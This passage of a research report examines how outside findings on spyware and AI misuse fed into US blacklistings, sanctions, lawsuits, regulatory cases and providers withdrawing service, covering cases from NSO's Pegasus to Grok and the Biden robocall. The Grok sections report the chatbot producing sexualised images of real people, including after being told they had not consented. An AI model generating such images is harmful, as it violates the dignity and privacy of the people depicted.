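| Spyware users targeted journalists and activists | Citizen Lab and Amnesty had found Pegasus on their phones | US intelligence, which remains secret |
| They targeted government officials and businesspeople | The Pegasus Project's leaked list included such people, among them President Macron of France | Other governments' investigations |
| They targeted academics and embassy workers | In July 2021, Microsoft named both groups among at least 100 victims of Candiru's spyware | Attacks on the United States' own diplomats |
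| Governments used the tools against critics abroad | In 2018, Citizen Lab had reported a Pegasus infection on the phone of a Saudi dissident in Canada | US intelligence on Saudi Arabia |

The rule's wording is especially close to Microsoft's account. Microsoft had started its investigation with a copy of the spyware that Citizen Lab gave it, so the lab may have indirectly influenced the wording. The rule also listed seven other names for Candiru. Citizen Lab had published at least five of them that July, although officials could also have found them in Israel's company register.

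Amnesty International's *US blacklisting of NSO Group recognizes spyware abuses* describes the decision as acknowledging what campaigners had said for years. But the rule that blacklisted the company bases its findings only on "investigative information", with no source named.

The timing suggests that the research mattered but was not enough by itself. Citizen Lab exposed the attack on Ahmed Mansoor in August 2016, but the United States did not list NSO until five years later, less than four months after the Pegasus Project and Citizen Lab's report on Candiru. Four Democratic members of Congress had responded to the Pegasus Project by urging the administration to consider listing NSO.

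The US government also had its own reasons for listing NSO. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* reports that, a month after the listing, news broke that Pegasus had infected the phones of US embassy staff in Uganda. An administration official told Reuters that the threat to US personnel was one reason for the action against NSO and similar companies. The date officials first learned of the attacks is not public. The government also had direct knowledge of Pegasus, because the FBI had bought a licence in 2019 to test it.

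Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that listing companies from a friendly country was unusual. Israeli officials reportedly had less than an hour's warning and were furious. The published research probably helped Washington defend the decision publicly, because officials could point to victims without revealing intelligence. But the danger to its own staff better explains why Washington was willing to offend an ally.

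NSO told CyberScoop that it was "dismayed" and would seek a reversal, arguing that its technology helped the United States by preventing terrorism and crime. In a fuller statement quoted by Arab News, it said its controls had led it to cut off government agencies that misused its products. In making this defence, NSO also conceded that some customers had misused Pegasus.

### Surveillance companies in Xinjiang

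The closest AI precedent involves facial recognition and police databases rather than chatbots. In May 2019, Human Rights Watch published an analysis of an app used by police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The organization had obtained a copy of the app and asked Cure53, a German security company, to reverse engineer it.

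The app connected officers to a central system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It prompted them to record details such as a person's height and the colour of their car, and sent them to investigate people for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity. It also treated dozens of common internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The app was strong evidence of what the authorities asked police to look for. But the researchers could not tell from it how the central system chose people to flag, because that happened on computers they could not examine.

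The code also contained a reference to Face++, a facial recognition product made by the Chinese company Megvii. Human Rights Watch initially reported this as evidence of Megvii's involvement, but later corrected its report. The Face++ code did not work, and Megvii appeared not to have helped develop the app. C4ADS faced a similar problem with the AI models named in CloudSeven's code.

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department added 20 Xinjiang police bodies and eight companies, including Megvii, SenseTime and the camera maker Hikvision, to its trade blacklist. It said they were implicated in human rights abuses that included high-technology surveillance of Muslim minorities.

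The details fit poorly with the idea that the Human Rights Watch report led to these listings. The report identified the app's developer as Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, which Commerce had already listed in August 2018 over military procurement. Of the eight newly listed companies, the app analysis had implicated only Megvii, and Human Rights Watch had withdrawn that claim four months before the listings.

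Other reporting matches the October list more closely. In April 2019, the New York Times reported that Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, all on the list, were among the suppliers of technology that police used to pick out Uyghurs. That month, more than 40 members of Congress also wrote to the administration to demand action over Xinjiang, drawing attention to Hikvision and its rival Dahua. The app report probably strengthened a case that others were already making. The government may also have been motivated by trade talks with China, which were days away when it announced the listings, although it denied any connection.

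There is a stronger case that IPVM, an American publication that covers the surveillance industry, influenced the listing of Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker. In December 2021 IPVM reported that Tiandy offered software to identify people's ethnicity and that its customers included Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It also found American chips from Intel in Tiandy's equipment. A year later, Commerce listed Tiandy for its role in the repression of Uyghurs and for helping the Revolutionary Guards obtain American products.

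Tiandy was much less famous than Hikvision, and the official reasons combined the same two accusations that IPVM had made. Officials were therefore less likely to combine them without having seen IPVM's work, although US intelligence agencies also watch the Revolutionary Guards' suppliers. IPVM probably influenced the decision, but only an official's account or an internal document could confirm this.

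The US Commerce Department has continued to list companies on human rights grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024) covers entities in China, Myanmar and Russia.

Public requests from politicians can make investigators' influence on listings easier to trace. According to Techdirt, lawmakers asked Commerce in September 2026 to list Appin, an Indian hacking company that Reuters had investigated. Appin had earlier won an Indian court order forcing Reuters to take down the story, but Reuters eventually got the order overturned. If Commerce lists Appin, investigators will be able to point to the lawmakers' request, as well as the timing, as evidence that their work contributed.

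### Whether misuse of generative AI has led to a listing

As of early December 2026, the United States is not known to have used outside evidence to list a company for misusing generative AI. Several Chinese AI companies are on the list, but for other reasons.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, which develops the GLM language models, to its trade blacklist, saying the company had used AI research to advance China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The accusation was about the company's help to the military and did not depend on anyone detecting misuse of GLM by its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), which announced the addition of 80 entities that March, also cited mainly military concerns. US officials similarly accused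 DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), American AI companies' complaints about distillation had not led to a listing by October 2026. Any such listing would have rested mainly on the companies' own records.

GoLaxy, the Chinese company whose leaked documents described AI-written propaganda, seems a more natural candidate. It is a named company outside the United States, and its files included profiles of members of Congress. There is no known listing of GoLaxy, although Chinese companies can appear on the list under unfamiliar English names.

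The legal test would probably not be the main obstacle. Officials would need only specific facts that gave them reasonable cause to see a significant risk, not proof that GoLaxy had run a particular campaign. Leaked documents could provide those facts if officials were satisfied they were genuine. But the administration has held back more than 100 listings that its own committee approved, so it may not want to add another Chinese company because of a university's research.

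### What happened to the companies

The listing hurt NSO quickly. The company's incoming chief executive resigned within days, citing the new circumstances, and by early 2022 NSO was in danger of defaulting on its debts. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in November 2021 that Israel had also cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools, from 102 to 37.

The Entity List was not the only cause of NSO's troubles. WhatsApp had sued the company in 2019, the Pegasus Project had damaged its reputation, and Apple sued it three weeks after the listing. A listing also works partly by deterring people it doesn't legally bind. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab predicted a "chilling effect on investors", although they could still legally invest in NSO.

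In 2025, American investors led by a Hollywood producer took over NSO, and David Friedman, US ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term, became its chair, according to *Spyware firm NSO's chief steps down as U.S. lifts sanctions* (2026). The company then published a report on its respect for human rights. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* describes the report as less informative than earlier ones because it did not say how many customers NSO had rejected, suspended or cut off. Critics saw it as part of a campaign to get off the Entity List and sell in the United States. Friedman's connections may help, but every department on the committee that decides on removals would still have to agree unless the president intervened.

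Candiru's spyware also remained in use. Citizen Lab's October 2026 report on Discover-Tech, the advertising firm, linked the spyware to attacks on Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025, more than two years after the listing. Israeli press reports in 2025 said that an American investment firm had bought Candiru's assets and moved them to a new company. If so, a supplier that checked only the names on the Entity List might not have connected the new company with Candiru.

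The government went further against Intellexa, the group of companies behind Predator. Commerce put four of the group's companies on the Entity List in July 2023, including Intellexa and the Hungarian firm Cytrox, according to the law firm Taft. The Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on people and companies in the group in March and September 2024. These were the first US sanctions over alleged misuse of phone-hacking spyware, according to Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026).

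On 30 December 2025, the Treasury removed Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou from its sanctions list. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Treasury gave no reason in its announcement but told Reuters that the removals followed its normal administrative process. The Treasury also said the three had asked it to reconsider and had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and its companies stayed on the list.

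If the three had left, lifting the sanctions would be a success, since sanctions are meant to change behaviour as well as punish it. But outsiders can't check whether they left without seeing the evidence they submitted. The decision came less than a month after Amnesty published leaked files about Intellexa's operations, so the timing did little to reassure people who investigate spyware.

Pegasus remained in use too. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes an attack that infected a student's iPhone between December 2025 and January 2026 without requiring a click. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protest movement, was also hacked with Pegasus in 2026. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital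 rights group, had by then documented at least 14 people targeted with advanced spyware before local elections in March.

Pegasus was still being used in Serbia after NSO had been on the Entity List for four years. The listing may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many more customers NSO would have had without it. A listing also doesn't restrict the company's customers, so whoever used Pegasus in Serbia did not break US export rules just by doing so, even if NSO needed American equipment to provide the service.

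### Why a listing suits a vendor better than an anonymous user

The Entity List works best against a company with a name, a stable business and a need for American products. NSO had all three, and the rule could give its street address in Herzliya for suppliers to check before shipping. C4ADS never found a registered company behind KT Smart Translation, and Viginum considered BlackCore to have no legal status. Commerce can list a trading name or an individual, but neither helps much if the operator can quickly switch to a new name.

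By listing NSO, the United States also acted against the maker of Pegasus, which hindered all of its customers at once. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is an American company and can't go on a list of foreign parties. If a scammer used ChatGPT, the government could list the scammer, but this would affect only one of the tool's users.

A listed operator might still be able to use an American model, because Commerce has generally not treated using software over the internet as an export if the customer doesn't download the program. A chatbot user receives only text, not the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightens the rules on remote computing, but it targets data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries of concern. It would not stop a propagandist from asking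 a chatbot for a few short posts. A provider can close the propagandist's account whether or not the operator is listed, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model that is already on the operator's computer.

Blocking sanctions could reach further, because they would forbid an American provider from serving the operator at all. But the provider would have to recognise the operator, who may have signed up under a false name or, like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, stolen someone else's access key.

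Trade blacklists and sanctions could still work against companies that sell AI misuse as a service. S2T, the company that Anthropic linked to a platform for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf, resembles a spyware vendor much more than a lone scammer. It appears to have offices, government customers and a product it wants to keep selling. HiSeven, the registered company behind the 007TG tools, had an agreement with a large cloud provider that it could lose. If outside investigators can identify such a company and document what its product does, a listing could drive away its suppliers and investors even if officials never learn which customer sent which message.

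## From findings to lawsuits, regulators and loss of access

Anyone with a legal claim can sue a company, though only a government can blacklist one. A published finding doesn't create a claim by itself. To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing, meaning the defendant's conduct injured them in a way the court can remedy. Citizen Lab could not have sued NSO Group over the attack on Ahmed Mansoor, even with strong evidence, because Mansoor was the one injured.

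The person suing also needs a defendant the court has jurisdiction over and evidence the court will admit. Someone who paid 900 euros to the fake letting agency has clearly lost money, but has dealt only with a chatbot called Clara. US courts sometimes let people sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records from a company that can identify him. A judge could make the AI provider reveal the account behind Clara, which an outside investigator can't do. But a lawyer would cost far more than 900 euros, and the account holder might live in a country whose courts wouldn't enforce the judgment.

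Public authorities avoid some of these problems. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, and a regulator can open a case on its own initiative and demand documents. A provider can act fastest because it can cut off a customer without going to court.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

In May 2019, WhatsApp discovered that attackers were using its voice-calling feature to install Pegasus. They had targeted about 1,400 devices (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). WhatsApp fixed the flaw and sued NSO in California that October. It had standing because NSO had used WhatsApp's servers and WhatsApp's engineers had spent time responding to the attack.

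Citizen Lab volunteered to help identify the targets and found more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among them. This made it much harder for NSO to present the case as being about catching terrorists. But WhatsApp's legal claims did not depend on the victims' occupations, since using a company's computers without permission can be illegal whoever the target is.

NSO spent almost three years arguing that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. It lost in two courts, and in January 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal.

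In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled without a trial that NSO had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service. According to Rijo, she found that an NSO system called the WhatsApp Installation Server had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers in California 43 times in May 2019. A lab with only a victim's phone might have found Pegasus on it, but could not have shown which WhatsApp servers carried the attack.

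The lawsuit also gave WhatsApp access to evidence from inside NSO. Its lawyers questioned NSO employees under oath, and the court ordered NSO to hand over documents. Hamilton imposed evidentiary sanctions on NSO for refusing to comply, according to *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit. These sanctions let a judge treat disputed facts as settled against the side that withheld the evidence.

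In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. The compensation covered WhatsApp's costs of responding to the attack, and none of it was for the people NSO's customers had spied on.

On 17 October 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. She limited them to nine times the compensation:

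9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

The total was therefore about $4.4 million. Because the punishment is tied to the compensation, a company that spends little on repairs after an attack can obtain only a small punishment for the attacker, even if the attack did great harm to its users.

The same ruling permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO may not create WhatsApp accounts or sell technology that interacts with the service, and must destroy code that depends on it. The order was probably a greater threat to NSO than the damages. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*, NSO had told Hamilton that such an order could "force NSO out of business".

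NSO appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, and MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) quotes her view that NSO had not made "a strong showing" that it would win on liability. Eleven organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the Committee to Protect Journalists, supported WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). No decision on the appeal was known by early December 2026.

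### Evidence too sensitive to show a court

WhatsApp soon accused NSO of breaking the injunction. In June 2026, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Meta said it had disrupted new attempts, linked to NSO, to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links.

The evidence came from one Meta investigator, Andrew Blaich. He attributed 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO based on how they were registered, device information, and connections to servers that Meta believed NSO controlled. WhatsApp published three of the malicious domain names, but it did not give the court the details behind Blaich's conclusions.

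Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October, without finding that NSO had obeyed the injunction. Contempt required "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil claims require, and she could not test Blaich's conclusions without the details. Hamilton said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

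Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". This is an exaggeration, because WhatsApp had won its main case in the same court. But that case concerned a 2019 attack through a flaw WhatsApp had long since fixed, so WhatsApp could explain the attack without revealing much. To prove contempt, it would have had to reveal methods it was still using.

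Courts can limit who sees sensitive evidence, for instance by sealing it or showing it only to the other side's lawyers and experts. WhatsApp would then have had to trust people working for NSO to keep WhatsApp's methods secret. Anthropic faced a similar problem when critics complained that they could not check its November 2025 report without technical details. Unlike readers, who can accept or doubt a report, a judge has to rule against a party that doesn't prove its case.

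Apple sued NSO in November 2021 for attacking iPhone users, but asked to drop the case in September 2024 because continuing could expose "vital security information". Apple also argued that defeating NSO would achieve less than it once would have, because other spyware companies had grown. It also doubted that it could get the evidence it needed from NSO, after reports that Israeli officials had seized some of NSO's files. Three months later, WhatsApp won a ruling on liability in its own case against NSO.

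People spied on with Pegasus have found it harder to sue. In January 2022, Citizen Lab and Access Now reported finding Pegasus on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. Journalists from the news site El Faro sued NSO in California that year, but a judge dismissed the case in March 2024 because he thought another country's courts were more suitable. An appeals court revived the case in July 2025.

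EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* argues that WhatsApp's success undermines NSO's complaint that American courts are inconvenient, since NSO's witnesses testified at the trial in California. This is persuasive on convenience, but the journalists would still have to prove that NSO itself was responsible for what its customer did, and they would rely much more on outside forensic work than WhatsApp did.

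### Regulators' cases over Grok

Outside researchers got unusually good evidence from Grok's public images, but it is hard to show that their studies prompted the official cases. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026, the day AI Forensics published its analysis of 20,000 images. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation a week later, citing "deeply concerning reports" without naming any study.

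Journalists linked Ofcom's investigation of X to different outside findings. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) says the investigation followed statements by the Internet Watch Foundation, while Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes the AI Forensics study. The statements and the study may both have added to the pressure on Ofcom, but neither article shows that Ofcom relied on them.

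Ofcom has named its outside sources in other work. In May 2026, it said it had independently reviewed evidence from eight organisations, including CCDH, about illegal hate and terrorist content on social media. For Grok, it collected its own evidence, sending X legally binding demands for information. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* also describes Ofcom's plan to have its researchers test Grok on X in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. Ofcom can explain to X exactly how it obtained such evidence, and doesn't have to defend someone else's sampling method.

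The investigation was still open in the last published update, on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had found some pornography on X that accounts could access without proving their age, though this was not directly related to Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must publish its provisional view and let X respond before it decides. It could then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

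Even a large fine would not deal with everything Grok does. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover images a chatbot makes for one user in private. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation that found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told those people had not consented.

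On 26 January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the European Union (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Image counts can show the extent of the harm, but X's own documents are better evidence of what it considered beforehand.

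X's annual risk reports may be a problem for the company. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". X might argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have assessed it.

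Vergnolle also states that people generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. CCDH's claim was weaker, because its figure was an estimate from a sample and some of the images may have been legal. If a regulator repeated Vergnolle's wording, X could easily contest it.

The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, and it was also under political pressure. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department had asked to support X's court challenge to an earlier €120 million fine. A European ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December, but it doesn't settle whether X broke the older rules.

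### American lawsuits over Grok

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew on outside research more openly. When he opened an investigation on 14 January, he cited an analysis of 20,000 images from the days between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. These figures match those of AI Forensics. Two days later, he ordered xAI to stop producing illegal sexual images.

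Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes Virginia's allegation that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode built to produce nudity". According to the summary in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the states claim the companies disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok.

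SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, responded that it had promptly tightened protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The states therefore have to prove claims about the companies' decisions as well as their users' behaviour. Outside image counts can help show that the harm was widespread, but the states will probably need internal messages or employees' testimony to show that weak safeguards were deliberate. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

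Newer laws could make such cases simpler. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned services that let people create nonconsensual sexual images, with fines of up to $500,000. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI tried and failed to block the law. Under such a law, a state can focus on what a service produces, which outsiders can test, rather than on whether the company misled its customers.

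Several individuals have also sued. Women who say Grok made sexual deepfakes of them have filed a proposed class action. The judge let them keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The judge also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI reuses abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

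On 18 November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she says users asked Grok to sexualise a photograph she had posted, and it replied with images showing her without her hijab. She says she reported the images to X and Grok around 2 January, but that at first they were hidden only from her.

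Al-Khatahtbeh's case depends on the images of her, her reports to the company and X's records of its response, not on how many other women Grok undressed. The outside studies could help someone Grok made images of later in January, because the published findings make it difficult for the companies to say they did not know about the problem. None of these private claims had led to a judgment by early December.

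### Nudify services in court

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. His chief deputy, Yvonne Meré, had suggested the case after reading news reports about schoolboys who used such tools on photographs of their classmates. The city then investigated the sites itself and found that people had visited them more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024.

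California law lets a city attorney sue over unlawful business practices, so Chiu did not need a victim willing to appear in court. Finding the defendants was harder. The complaint named several companies and one individual in different countries, but had to identify some operators only as "Does".

By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving people in California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. But many other sites remained easy to find, as ISD's 2026 count showed. Ofcom has also fined a nudify site, although for lacking robust age checks rather than for the images it made.

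In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company behind the app CrushAI. That January, the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had reported finding more than 8,000 advertisements for the app on Meta's services in two weeks. CBS News later found hundreds of advertisements for nudify tools. Meta said it sued because Joy Timeline had repeatedly got around its advertising checks.

Meta had the records it needed to identify the advertising accounts, and it could claim that Joy Timeline had broken its rules. But Meta had also taken money for the advertisements. Public embarrassment probably explains the timing of the lawsuit better than new evidence does, because Meta could have examined its own records before Mantzarlis did. Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis helped to found, later showed that such advertisements were still appearing on Meta's services.

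### Penalties for the Biden robocall

Pindrop correctly found that the fake Biden voice probably came from ElevenLabs, but this did not show who had sent the calls. Investigators followed phone companies' records, and in early February 2024 New Hampshire's attorney general traced the calls to a Texas company, Life Corporation. Later that month, the magician who had made the recording told NBC News that Steve Kramer had hired him, and Kramer admitted it.

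In September 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false caller number, which belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The fine therefore did not depend on which AI model had made the voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed to pay $1 million the month before.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025. Kramer had admitted his part in the calls and said he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. Jurors don't have to explain their verdict, but since there was little doubt about the recording or its source, identifying the model more accurately would probably not have changed the result.

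A group of voters was more successful in a civil case, in which a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay three of them $22,500. The outcomes differed partly because the FCC had to establish that Kramer had used a false number to cause harm or deceive people, while the prosecutors had to prove crimes against voters beyond reasonable doubt.

### When a provider withdraws its service

A provider can stop serving a customer who breaks its terms without a court order. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account behind the robocall within a week, and OpenAI banned three accounts linked to scams after receiving information from the Associated Press.

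Reporting by the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call prompted one of the most important decisions of this kind. On 6 August 2025, they reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence. The documents suggested the unit held about 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, and some interviewees said officers had used the recordings to choose targets for air strikes.

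The documents were good evidence of the unit's relationship with Microsoft and of how much storage it used. The evidence that officers had used the recordings in air strikes came from anonymous interviews, and Microsoft's storage records could not confirm it.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help with a review. To respect the customer's privacy, Microsoft said, it examined its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, rather than the customer's stored content. On 25 September, it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It then disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

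An earlier review, which Microsoft announced in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft learned from the new reporting which unit and data centres to examine. It checked the journalists' claims independently in that it used its own records, but it probably would not have looked in the right place without their reporting.

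Most of the public evidence concerned data storage rather than an AI model, so the case is only a partial precedent for AI misuse. It also shows how easily a large customer can move. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud service instead. Microsoft did not end its other contracts with the Israeli military.

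### How the cases compare

| Case | Time to consequence | Most important evidence | What happened to the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp v. NSO | Five years and seven months from discovery to the liability ruling | WhatsApp's records and evidence from NSO | Meta alleges new attempts, but could not prove them to the court |
| Official cases over Grok | None decided about 11 months after the first studies | Not yet clear; regulators are gathering their own | Fell on X after restrictions, but continued elsewhere |
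| San Francisco's nudify suit | About ten months from the suit to the announced closures | The city's investigation of public websites | Ten sites closed or blocked Californians; others stayed open |
| Meta's suit over CrushAI | Five months from the first report to the suit | Outside counts of advertisements, then Meta's records | Other nudify tools kept advertising |
| Biden robocall | Eight months from the call to the $6 million fine | Phone records and Kramer's admission | No known repeat by Kramer |
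| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Seven weeks from publication to loss of service | Leaked documents, then Microsoft's business records | Reportedly moved to another provider |

These times are only roughly comparable, because a lawsuit is an early step and a ruling comes near the end, but the cases moved fastest when a company could check a finding in its own records and act alone. X first restricted Grok within four days of the AI Forensics study, long before any regulator could have reached a decision. Political pressure and press coverage make it hard to attribute the restrictions to the study alone.

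Outside evidence mattered most at the start. It gave Microsoft a particular unit to look for and made public Meta's failure to stop nudify advertisements. Companies and authorities then relied mainly on records the outside investigators could not see. In the robocall case, even successfully identifying the model contributed little to the penalties.

Whether misuse moved elsewhere depended largely on what the operator could use instead. NSO can't easily replace WhatsApp, because it has to reach people on the services they already use. A surveillance agency can rent storage from another company, and someone who wants a fake nude can visit another website. The injunction against NSO may therefore matter more than Microsoft's far quicker decision, provided WhatsApp can prove violations without revealing how it detects them.
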